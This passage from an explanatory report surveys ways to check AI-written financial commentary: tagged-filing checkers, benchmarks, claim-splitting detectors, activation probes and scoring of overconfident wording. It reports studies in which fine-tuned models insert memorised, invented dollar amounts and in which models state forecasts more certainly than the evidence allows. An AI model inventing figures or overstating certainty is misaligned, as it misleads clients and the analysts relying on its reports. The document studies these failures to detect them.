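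### Tagged filings as a source of reference figures

Anyone could type Norwick's few figures into a table by hand, but for real companies listed in the US, much of such a table already exists. These companies must file their accounts with the SEC in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each number. The tag identifies the measure, such as current accounts payable, and the file also records the company, period and unit. A separate part of the file lists which items add up to which subtotals.

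Hall and colleagues built their checker on these tags. A language model reads the question and proposes what to look up, but the values come only from the filing. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of equations can all be true at once, then compares the result with the answer. Apple's operating expenses in its 2025 financial year were $34,550 million of research and development plus $27,601 million of selling and administrative costs, so the checker approves an answer of $62,151 million and rejects other amounts. It abstains when it can't establish the facts or the formula.

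The check was tested on answers from six models to 600 questions built from tagged filings, and to 470 questions from two existing tests, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA. It approved no answer known to be wrong. A judge model given the same GPT-5.5 answers approved 9 wrong ones in FinanceBench and 31 in TAT-DQA.

The checker also raised false alarms. On the 600 tagged questions, it rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers, 37 of which were right. In one false alarm, it compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026. In another, it confused the value of property and equipment before depreciation with the value after. The solver's arithmetic was correct in such cases, but the checker had given it the wrong problem.

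The checker was also less useful on questions that were not designed for it. It abstained on 30% of GPT-5.5's answers in FinanceBench and 20% in TAT-DQA, even though Hall and colleagues had chosen TAT-DQA questions with matching tagged filings. None of the 34 FinanceBench answers it approved was wrong, but this sample is smaller, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

For commentary, the biggest limitation of XBRL is delay, because companies usually announce results in a press release and the tagged report may follow days or weeks later. A broker writing about Norwick on 28 October would probably have only the release. Tagged accounts also contain no share prices and few of the figures that managers mention when discussing the business.

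Some measures have no standard tag. US accounting rules do not define free cash flow, for example, so the checker has to calculate it from other items. Cash flow statements in US quarterly reports cover the year to date, so the checker also has to subtract the six-month total from the nine-month total to get a third-quarter figure. If it skips this step, it will compare a three-month figure with a nine-month total.

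Where tags do exist, some are so alike that it is hard to choose between them. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem. Companies also restate old results, so one quarter can have two official values. Restated figures caused 31% of the false alarms in tests by Guo and colleagues. Their system uses the most recent filing and marks the conflict, which suits a note about the present but not one about what investors knew at the time.

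### Invented figures at three levels of difficulty

How often a model invents figures, and how many of them a simple detector finds, are separate questions. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, measured both. They sorted invented quantities by how hard they are to detect:

- **Currency amounts**, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a text pattern can find.
- **Bare quantities**, such as "3.3 billion" with no currency, which require the detector to extract every number and compare it with the source.
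- **Implied quantities**, such as "maintained stable debt levels", which contain no number. Percentages without a source also count here.

They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from 2023, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on specialised examples. They trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and another on those examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculations.

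Each version summarised the same 240 texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained absolute figures, such as amounts of money, and the rest had none, though they might include percentages. The table gives the share of summaries that the automatic detector flagged.

| Version | Currency amounts | Bare quantities | Implied quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
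| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98%, but the detailed counts show 218 summaries out of 240, which is the 90.8% in this table. The abstract's figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. The original model's 5.4% is also slightly off, since the counts add up to 15 summaries, or 6.3%.

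The results are clearest for texts without absolute figures, because any amount of money in their summaries must be invented and the detector doesn't have to match it to the source. The original model included an amount of money in 0.8% of cases, the version trained on writing in 96.7%, and the version with calculation training in 90.0%.

Many of the invented amounts recurred across summaries. The version with calculation training put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. The version trained only on writing never used that amount, but put "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries. The original model used neither. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that the model inserts memorised values regardless of the input.

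One of the real texts described 142% growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue and contained no dollar amounts. The original model kept the 142% figure. Both fine-tuned versions replaced it with revenue of USD 1.3 billion and a lower growth rate, 13% in one and 11% in the other, and added an operating cash flow of about USD 1 billion.

A tester can therefore check for invented amounts without a source pack, by collecting the amounts from many notes and looking for any that recur across unrelated companies. Li and Liu recommend treating a pattern as a warning if it appears in more than 10% of outputs. Repeated amounts are better evidence of invention than repeated phrases, because a stock phrase can introduce a correct number. The version trained on writing produced one of the suspect patterns in every summary of synthetic texts with figures, but the detector found invented currency amounts in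 only 59% of those summaries.

Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations made the invention of amounts worse, but the evidence for that is weaker. On the clean half of the test, the version with calculation training invented amounts slightly less often than the one without. The whole increase came from texts with figures, where the detector is less reliable. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, they trained another version on 3,500 writing examples, and it scored 64.6%. But that version is a poor comparison because it tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventing anything.

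The first finding, that a small model can lose nearly all its restraint after 1,000 examples, is much more secure. It is unknown whether a large current model would do the same. The training examples were synthetic and narrow, and summaries that routinely reported an operating cash flow may have taught the model to supply one every time. A firm that fine-tunes its own model should run the test with texts that contain no figures, before and after training.

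### How the detector compared with human readers

To test the detector, two annotators independently labelled a sample of summaries covering 50 of the texts. Li and Liu measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They then compared the detector's results with the labels on which both annotators agreed.

| Type of invented quantity | False positive rate | False negative rate | Agreement between annotators |
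|---|---|---|---|
| Currency amounts | 13.0% | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| Bare quantities | 3.8% | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| Implied quantities | 12.0% | 45.7% | 0.45 |

The detector caught almost all invented currency amounts, but it also raised seven false alarms, six of them on amounts that the original model had copied correctly from real annual reports. A proper conversion and matching step should have prevented these six. The same fault explains why the detector flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real texts with figures, most of them wrongly if Li and Liu's own inspection is right.

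The detector missed nearly half of the bare quantities that the annotators found. Of its 34 misses, 32 came from texts without absolute figures, so the 0% rate it reported for those texts, for every version of the model, can't be right. The definition is part of the problem, because "USD 3.3 billion" contains the bare quantity "3.3 billion", and the annotators disagreed about whether to count it twice. The overall rates of 34.6% and 45.8% for the fine-tuned versions are therefore hard to interpret.

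Implied quantities were difficult for everyone. Most of the detector's false alarms came from the original model's accurate paraphrases of statements such as "remained stable". The original model therefore appears to do worst in that column of the earlier table, although Li and Liu judge its true rate to be close to zero.

The error rates may be too low, since they leave out every summary on which the annotators disagreed, and those are likely to be the hard ones. The rates also undermine Li and Liu's recommendation to deploy a model only if fewer than 5% of its summaries contain invented currency amounts. On a similar mix of texts, a detector with a false positive rate of 13.0% would flag about 13% of the summaries from a model that invented nothing, so that model would be rejected.

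### Turning annual reports into a test

Li and Liu got their cleanest results from texts with no amounts to copy. Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the right figure is available and the model has to find it or work it out.

The test uses annual reports that companies in the S&P 500 share index filed in 2024, and removes figures, one at a time, from the section in which managers discuss the results. The model receives the sentence with the gap, the sentences on either side, and the section's tables. For Norwick, the task might be to complete "Revenue rose by ___ to $412 million." The published figure is the correct answer, so a firm can build the same test from its own documents without writing an answer key.

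A gap is useful only if it has a single answer that agrees with the tables and can be worked out from them. In a pilot with nine companies, financial experts examined 1,124 figures and found that only 300 could be worked out from the tables. The other 73% had no source in the tables or nearby text. A checker that had only those tables would flag most of the true figures in the section, so the source pack has to cover much more than the accounts.

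For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label which gaps were answerable, and kept the 2,406 that all three labelled as answerable. In the pilot, 276 of 287 such unanimous labels were correct. This method probably leaves out some of the hardest questions, and the same three models were among the 16 tested.

The pilot has the more trustworthy breakdown by difficulty, because people assigned the categories:

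| Model | Direct lookup (212 questions) | One measure over time or across categories (58) | Two measures (22) | Several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |

Accuracy falls from left to right, but the last column rests on eight questions. The main test adds only ten more of that kind. Across both, Gemini answered 15 of 18 correctly, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 six. In the main test, Gemini actually did better on calculations with two measures (96.3%) than on direct lookup (91.8%). So the decline is clear for GPT-4.1 and less so for Gemini. (Claude's category scores in the main test imply about 92% overall, while the paper reports 95.6%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.)

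In one multi-step question, a property fund bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. The missing figure was the price of the fund's stake, $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. Gemini worked out the centre's total debt from a table that listed $7.2 million of debt for an 18.1% share, then subtracted the total from the price and took 90% of the remainder. Without intermediate rounding, this calculation gives $20.1 million, so a checker that ignored the rounding of the inputs would have flagged the company's own figure of $20.2 million.

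Weaker models often gave the right digits but the wrong scale, for example answering "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting scale errors alone would have raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. These errors are among the easiest for a checker to catch, because the answer is off by a factor of exactly a thousand or a million.

### Newer models on similar questions

All 16 of those models are now old. More recent ones have taken similar tests, with different questions.

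Ravnik and colleagues tested models on 24 synthetic spreadsheets modelled on those of real private equity funds. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, together scored 93.6% on simple lookups and 76.2% on sums, averages and similar calculations. Their accuracy fell to 33.3% on the hardest category, but all the questions in it were versions of a single question about the median ratio of debt to earnings. The models received the spreadsheet as plain text and answered directly. It would be safer to have the model choose the cells and let ordinary code do the calculation.

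*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on full sets of Chinese company accounts, with and without the formula for the requested measure. Some questions required one figure and others a whole table.

| Model | One figure, formula given | One figure, no formula | Table, formulas given | Table, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
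| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

Every model scored at least 12 percentage points lower without the formula. A broker can remedy this by putting the definition of each measure in the prompt and using the same definition in the checker.

Tong and colleagues also argue that producing a table weakens a model's reasoning. The scores alone don't establish this, because a table fails if any figure in it is wrong, and the average table has about eight figures. If errors were independent, a model that got 96% of figures right would get only about 72% of eight-figure tables entirely right, which is close to Gemini's result with formulas.

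Their examples of errors are more informative. When filling in tables, models took figures from the neighbouring column, which belonged to another period. The 9.8% in the Norwick note is the same kind of mistake, and so are many of the "right number, wrong account" errors that Zhu and colleagues found in newer models. If a tester has time to build only one check beyond searching for the number, it should check that the figure comes from the right period.

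## Using trained detectors on claims that cannot be matched directly

Suppose the model had left out the 9.8% and written "Margins widened on strong demand." A program that compares numbers can still test "widened", but it has no figure to compare with "strong demand", and it will probably ignore "on", which presents demand as the cause.

Suppose also that the release contains the sentence "Volumes grew in every region, while higher ingredient costs weighed on the margin." Most analysts would accept growing volumes as evidence of strong demand, though a strict one might ask how much they grew. Nobody should accept the claimed cause, because the margin fell and the company attributed the fall to ingredient costs. A checker has to reach both conclusions even though the release contains neither "strong" nor "demand".

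For claims that cannot be matched directly, testers use a *detector*, a model that reads a claim and a passage and estimates whether the passage supports the claim. Some detectors are small models trained on labelled examples, while others are large general models prompted to do the task.

### Splitting, searching, labelling and combining

The usual method has four steps. The checker splits the text into self-contained claims, retrieves passages that bear on each one, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found, and combines the labels. If all goes well, the margin sentence becomes three claims:

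| Claim | Passage in the release | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Norwick's operating margin widened in the third quarter of 2026 | 9.1%, against 9.8% | Contradicted |
| Demand for Norwick's products was strong in that quarter | "Volumes grew in every region" | Supported |
| Strong demand caused the margin to widen | Ingredient costs "weighed on the margin" | Contradicted |

The sentence fails, and the writer can see why. A mistake at any of the four steps can change that result.

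If the checker doesn't split the sentence, it may accept the whole sentence based on the line about volumes alone. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this as a recurring error, in which the model treats a compound statement as one unit and accepts it on partial evidence.

The checker can also split the sentence badly. "Margins widened" and "demand was strong" are both faithful to the original, but they omit the claim about the cause. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Market commentary may well be harder to split, because a phrase like "margins widened" names no company, period or type of margin. *The Warrant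 Gap* (2026) tries a partial remedy by checking each part a second time alongside the whole claim.

The search for passages can also go wrong. If it returns only the line about volumes, the right label for "margins widened" changes from contradicted to not found. If it returns last year's release, and the margin did widen that year, the false claim passes.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on rumours posted on Twitter during news events. Annotators marked the evidence for each part of each rumour, and Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the verdicts. The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims, so guessing gives 50%.

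Qwen scored 61% when it judged whole claims. Splitting the claims and supplying the correct label for each part made no real difference when every part came with all the evidence, but the score rose to 66% when each part came with only the evidence relevant to it. When Qwen had to label the parts itself, it scored 64% with only the relevant evidence and 44%, worse than guessing, with all of it. The last two figures come from a small test portion of the data, so the comparison is rough. Splitting therefore helps only if the search finds the relevant evidence for each part.

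Bad evidence can mislead a detector even when it also has the right passage. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) assembled 755 annotated answers about US annual reports. Adding noisy entries from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) made most of the detectors they tested perform worse, and judge models tended to rely more on those entries than on the text.

When labelling parts of a claim, a mistaken "not found" is usually less harmful than a mistaken "supported". Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen's labels with those of a smaller, more cautious model. The cautious model left 35% of the parts unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen. Its labels were much less accurate, but with the relevant evidence they still led to a balanced accuracy of 60% for whole claims, compared with 64% using Qwen's labels. That result varied a lot between runs. The cautious model recognised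 only 4% of the false parts, while Qwen recognised 31%. Labelling the Norwick sentence "not found" would hold it back, but the writer wouldn't learn that the margin had fallen.

Guo and colleagues also refuse to treat missing evidence as support. Their checker marks such a claim unverifiable and searches again.

The last step is to combine the labels. The strict rule passes a sentence only if every part has support. It correctly rejects the Norwick sentence, but it raises more false alarms as the number of claims grows. If a checker passes 90% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will pass 73% of fully supported sentences with three claims and only 43% of fully supported notes with eight. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight drop in performance under this rule and attributes it partly to inessential details that are hard to verify. Averaging the labels is too lenient, because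 five correct details and one invented cause still score 83%.

### The newest general-purpose checkers

The main public ranking of claim checkers uses LLM-AggreFact, a test of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each with a source text and a human label. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their own system had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best published result in mid-November 2026. That best result came from nimble-v4-max, a Bespoke Labs model that returns probabilities instead of text. The top five published systems were within one percentage point of each other.

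GauntletScore divides a claim into parts and checks each part with two commercial models. It uses a third unless the first two both rate the claim as supported with high confidence, and it counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree. Averaged over the datasets, it kept 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, kept 89% and caught 67%. The balanced accuracies differ by only 1.7 points, but the single model lets through a third of the unsupported claims instead of just under a quarter.

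The dataset most like market commentary pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, which are often right except for one detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the single model caught 21. Much of the gain came from checking the summaries one sentence at a time. The same strictness did harm on claims from Wikipedia, where GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, against 88% for the single model. It often rejected claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail, so it might well reject "strong demand" too.

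Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they published its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score. None of the eleven datasets is specifically financial.

For financial text, the best comparison covers older checkers. Guo and colleagues ran several on 1,200 answers to questions about company filings, with labels from financial experts:

| Checker | Faulty claims found | Flags that were right |
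|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 77% | 69% |
| HHEM, a small general detector from Vectara | 74% | 79% |
| FActScore, which splits text but treats all claims alike | 79% | 74% |
| Guo and colleagues' own detector | 90% | 93% |

Guo and colleagues' detector sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. It was also trained on financial examples. Fine-tuning HHEM on 500 such examples closed about a third of the gap between the two, so familiarity with the subject explains part of the detector's lead but probably not all of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the training examples, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote the test answers. On text from two other models, the detector's combined score fell by three to four points. Testing the newest general checkers on the same answers would be useful.

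### Evidence buried in a long filing

A detector that works well on a short release may work less well on a full annual report. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests this on four types of US filing: annual reports (10-K), reports of major events (8-K), summary prospectuses for funds (497K), and the documents companies send to shareholders before a vote (DEF 14A).

Ji and colleagues started with excerpts of about 500 tokens and made sets of a question, an excerpt and an answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote both faithful and hallucinated answers, and human experts validated some of the sets. The researchers then added other text from real filings to each excerpt, for a total of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, and placed the excerpt at the beginning, middle or end.

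The question and answer stay the same throughout, so a change in the detector's verdict must come from the length of the context, the position of the evidence, the added text or chance. For Norwick, the tester could ask why the margin changed and hide the line about ingredient costs among thirty pages on other years and divisions.

Detection got worse as the contexts grew, and models without special training had serious difficulty. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the same kind of data substantially improved detection.

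That improvement calls for caution. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while at least half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and clear at least half of the faithful answers, giving a balanced accuracy of at least 75% without checking any filing.

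A fine-tuned model could learn the same shortcut. A broker should test it on sound and faulty notes of equal length before relying on it.

Overlap in wording is also an unreliable test. Chen and colleagues measured the share of each answer's short word sequences that also appear in the source. The median was 34% for hallucinated answers and 55% for faithful ones, but the faithful answers fell into two groups. Some were nearly word-for-word copies, while others paraphrased so freely that they overlapped less than most of the hallucinations, so a threshold on overlap would wrongly flag them.

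### A good average can hide a weak spot

Ji and colleagues count 81.3% of PHANTOM's hallucinations as misrepresenting the source and only 0.8% as contradicting it. A high score on a set dominated by one kind of error doesn't show how a detector will handle other kinds.

Chen and colleagues had a language model write nine types of hallucination for each of 454 questions. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers were hallucinations. They then ran a detector that had to label each answer with a type of error or as sound. The table shows how often it labeled a hallucinated answer as sound.

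| Type of hallucination | Missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory, such as an invented requirement | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 6.8% |
| Temporal, such as a wrong period | 11.1% |
| Entity, such as a wrong name | 17.6% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Instruction drift | 28.5% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |

The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%. A program that flagged every answer would have scored 89%, because only 11% of the answers were sound. The counts imply that the detector wrongly flagged only about a dozen of the 431 sound answers, so nearly all its errors were unsound answers it failed to flag.

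The average depends on the mix of errors. This detector would have missed 6% if the test had included only regulatory and numerical hallucinations, and 42% if it had included only reasoning errors and errors in PHANTOM's original style. The invented cause in "margins widened on strong demand" is closest to an unsupported inference, a type the detector missed about a quarter of the time. A broker who tested it only with altered numbers would not see those misses.

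For most types, the detector was more likely to miss an answer that strayed far from the correct one than an answer with a small edit. One possible reason is that an altered number clearly conflicts with the source, while a free rewrite leaves less to compare. This is a problem for checking commentary, which rewrites its source freely.

Context length made no difference, with 19% to 24% of hallucinations missed in every length band. This seems to conflict with PHANTOM, but the two studies used different answers, and Chen and colleagues examined the effect of length only on missed hallucinations, not on false alarms.

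A new prompt then split the decision into two steps. The detector first classifies the answer as a hallucination or not, then assigns a type only if it is one. Accuracy on the first step rose to 95.6%, and the share of hallucinations assigned the right type rose from 44.7% to 56.1%.

Deciding in this order is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the new detector also received the correct answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than checking one against a filing, and a broker who already had the correct answer wouldn't need a detector. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the original detector. One table lists 100% accuracy on temporal hallucinations, but the more detailed analysis, the source of the miss rates above, reports that it missed 11.1% of them.

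Even when given the correct answer, the new detector correctly identified the type of only 16% of reasoning errors and 9% of cases of instruction drift. Its flags may be useful, but they don't reliably show what kind of fix a sentence needs.

### Reading the model's activations

These detectors all work on finished text. A *probe* is a small classifier that instead uses the *activations* of the model that wrote the text, which are long lists of numbers the model computes as it produces each token. The probe checks these numbers for patterns that tend to accompany wrong answers.

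*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a probe can find errors that a model makes without showing doubt. It used two existing sets of questions with numerical answers. FinQA supplied about 6,100 questions that financial analysts had written about filings by S&P 500 companies, and TAT-QA supplied 1,138 about tables in annual reports. Three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each read an excerpt, reasoned step by step and gave a number. A program graded the answers, allowing a difference of up to 2% and some changes of scale, such as percentages written as decimals.

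To measure intrinsic confidence, Wang had the models answer the questions eight more times and counted an answer as confident only if all eight repeats agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

The probe averages the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model over all the tokens of the answer. This gives a list *h* of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. The score is σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Wang fitted *w* and *b* to answers already graded right or wrong, then tested the probe on questions about other documents.

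The baselines were two signals from the model's output that take little compute to obtain: the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens, and its reply when asked whether its answer was true. The table gives AUROC for confident FinQA answers only.

| Model | Confident but wrong, as a share of all answers | Best single output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
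| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe has a clear lead for all three models, but its scores are less impressive when compared with a control. In a pilot, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text.

The probe in the "before the answer" column reads the activations before the model has written a word, and it does nearly as well. There is no answer yet to check for mistakes, so the probe must be detecting the sort of question that the model tends to get wrong.

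The lead over a combination of all the output signals was largest for calculation and sign errors, many of which a checker that can recompute the figure would catch anyway. The lead was smaller where the model had used the wrong figure from the filing, the error that put the 9.8% in the Norwick note.

The probe's advantage over the combined output signals depended on the model. A reviewer who could read only 20% of the FinQA answers would catch 45% of Qwen's errors by choosing answers by probe score, compared with 38% using the combined output signals and 20% choosing at random. For Llama, the probe and the combined signals would each catch 38%.

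On TAT-QA, the probe's lead among confident answers was smaller for all three models. There were only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, too few to establish the lead for two of them.

When a probe trained on one set of questions was tested on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals, which need no training. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that all the detectors of this kind they analysed were close to random on unfamiliar data.

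Research from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is more encouraging. Probes trained to spot false names and similar details in long texts also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems. Labelled text from one model could also train probes for others, which would spread the cost of labelling. Because the results are mixed, a firm should assume that it needs to retrain and retest its probe for each task.

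### Cost, access and blind spots

| | Text-based detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The text and the source pack | The activations of the model that wrote the text |
| Works on a model available only through a vendor | Yes | No |
| Running cost | One or more extra model calls | One weighted sum per answer |
| Training data | Claims with passages and labels, or none if a general model does the job | Answers from the task itself, graded right or wrong |
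| What it returns | A label, and often the passage behind it | A score |

Access to a model's activations determines which detector many brokers can use. Brokers normally can't see the activations of a model that runs on a vendor's servers, so they can use a probe only with a model they host themselves. A text-based detector works with any model, and with notes that people wrote.

Text-based checking is cheap enough that cost is seldom the deciding factor. Guo and colleagues report a cost per answer of $0.003 for their own detector, $0.001 for HHEM and $0.047 for GPT-4o. If a note costs about as much to check as an answer, checking the 1,600 notes from the earlier test plan would cost about $5 with their detector and $75 with GPT-4o. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to grade the answers used to train it. Wang could use a program for this because every answer was a number.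 For sentences such as "margins widened on strong demand", people would probably have to do much of the grading.

Text-based detectors depend on what the search finds. Guo and colleagues tried their detector for four weeks with 24 analysts, who reported 27 missed errors. More than half involved calculated figures whose inputs were not in the retrieved passages. Even when the search succeeds, a label of "supported" means only that the claim agrees with the source, which may be wrong.

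A probe needs no search, but it doesn't compare the text with the source. Wang's probe gives one score for a whole answer, so it wouldn't show which claim to doubt in a note with eight. Wang tested it only on numerical answers from small models and compared it only with confidence signals, so there is no direct comparison between a probe and a text-based detector on the same answers.

Analysts in the trial by Guo and colleagues most valued an explanation of the specific conflict, with the source's figure beside the model's. A text-based detector can do the same for the Norwick sentence by showing the writer the two margins and the line about ingredient costs, whereas a probe can give only a low score.

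## Measuring whether the wording is more certain than it should be

Suppose the release had contained "We expect to meet our full-year target if ingredient costs ease", and the model turned it into "Norwick will meet its full-year target." A detector may well label this claim as supported because the release makes a similar one, even though the model dropped both "expect" and the condition about costs. To catch this, a checker has to measure how certain each sentence sounds and compare that with how certain it should sound.

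### Scoring how certain a sentence sounds

The simplest method is to search the text for words on a list. Hedges such as "may" and "likely" lower the certainty score, and words such as "certainly" raise it. This takes almost no compute and anyone can inspect the list, but the search ignores context. It can mistake "certain" in "certain regions" or "it is not certain" for a sign of confidence, and the month of May for a hedge.

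Lists of hedging terms also miss some hedges. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini word answers at four levels of confidence. Only 67.5% of the English wordings contained a term from a published list of hedges. High-confidence wordings need no hedge, but they made up about a quarter of the total, so the list must have missed hedges in some of the rest.

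A sentence with no hedge should score near the top for certainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that readers rely on plain answers even more than on answers with words such as "definitely". Deleting "certainly" from the Norwick forecast leaves "Norwick will beat its full-year target", which may mislead clients just as much.

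A finer method gives each phrase a number. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the response. The values below come from a prompt used in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) to tell models what 17 common phrases should mean.

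| Phrase | Value |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 |
| Highly likely | 0.87 |
| Likely | 0.71 |
| Probably | 0.69 |
| About even | 0.51 |
| Unlikely | 0.21 |
| Highly unlikely | 0.11 |

A confident negative forecast gets a low score on this scale. For example, "Norwick is highly unlikely to beat its target" scores 0.11. The checker should restate it as "Norwick will not beat its target" and score that claim at 0.89, so that negative forecasts can also count as overconfident.

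Assigning each phrase a single number also leaves out how vague it is. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase might express. The average range was 0.23 wide in English, and between 0.22 and 0.29 across the languages. If "likely" covers 0.60 to 0.83 for a typical reader, a gap of 0.05 between wording and evidence is too small to matter, so a tester should flag only gaps larger than the phrase's own range.

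### Judge models and human ratings

Most recent studies give a judge model a few scored examples, then have it rate whole sentences in new text. Gani and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings with human ones using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.884 on 300 short answers with a hedge written into each, but only 0.629 on 759 longer texts, where the judge's scores account for about 40% of the variation in the human ones.

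The higher figure probably overstates the judge's performance, because the judge's instructions include four of the phrases that readers had rated, such as "probably" and "about even", with scores. The longer texts are also a better guide to how the judge would perform on commentary, where one sentence may contain a hedge, a reason and a condition.

The score also depends on how many answers the judge rates at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, reached 0.827 on the short answers when it rated 20 at a time, but 0.436 when it rated them one at a time. A tester who changes the judge or the batch size therefore has to repeat the comparison with human raters.

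A small model trained on human ratings may do better than a large model used as a judge. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of hedged answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Their model had a root-mean-square error of about 7 points, against 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt and 17 for GPT-5 with the 2024 prompt from Yona, Aharoni and Geva. It also ran in about a second, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes.

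The trained model had an advantage, though, because its training and test data came from the same pool of raters. Tao and colleagues also discarded about three quarters of the ratings as unreliable or too far from the average, which makes the remaining ones easier to predict. Only 64 of the 1,622 test expressions were meant to convey high confidence, the part of the scale that matters most in a test for overconfidence.

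### Different readers, different languages

Human ratings are not a very reliable reference. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language sort GPT-4o's wordings into weak, moderate and strong. The raters' agreement was only fair to moderate, with a multi-rater version of kappa ranging from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English.

They also asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in everyday Japanese, so a polite "I think" may be less of a warning. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese raters gave lower values to highly confident phrases, while Italian and Hindi raters gave higher values to doubtful ones. With only seven to ten raters per language, a few unusual people could account for some of these differences.

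A broker who publishes in several languages should therefore not score the English note and assume that its translation sounds equally cautious.

### Three standards for "too certain"

A sentence can have a decisiveness score of 0.95 without being overconfident. "Revenue was $412 million", for example, should score at least that high. Whether a sentence is too certain depends on what the tester compares it with.

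- **Evidence**: the wording should be no stronger than the source pack allows.
- **Consistency**: the wording should match the model's intrinsic confidence, for example how often it makes the same claim in fresh attempts.
- **Track record**: the wording should match how often such statements prove true.

Here is how they apply to "Norwick will certainly beat its full-year target", if "will certainly" scores 0.95.

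| Standard | Too certain if | Acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The release has no target and no forecast, as here | Sales have already passed a published target |
| Consistency | 10 of 20 fresh notes make the same forecast | 19 of 20 do |
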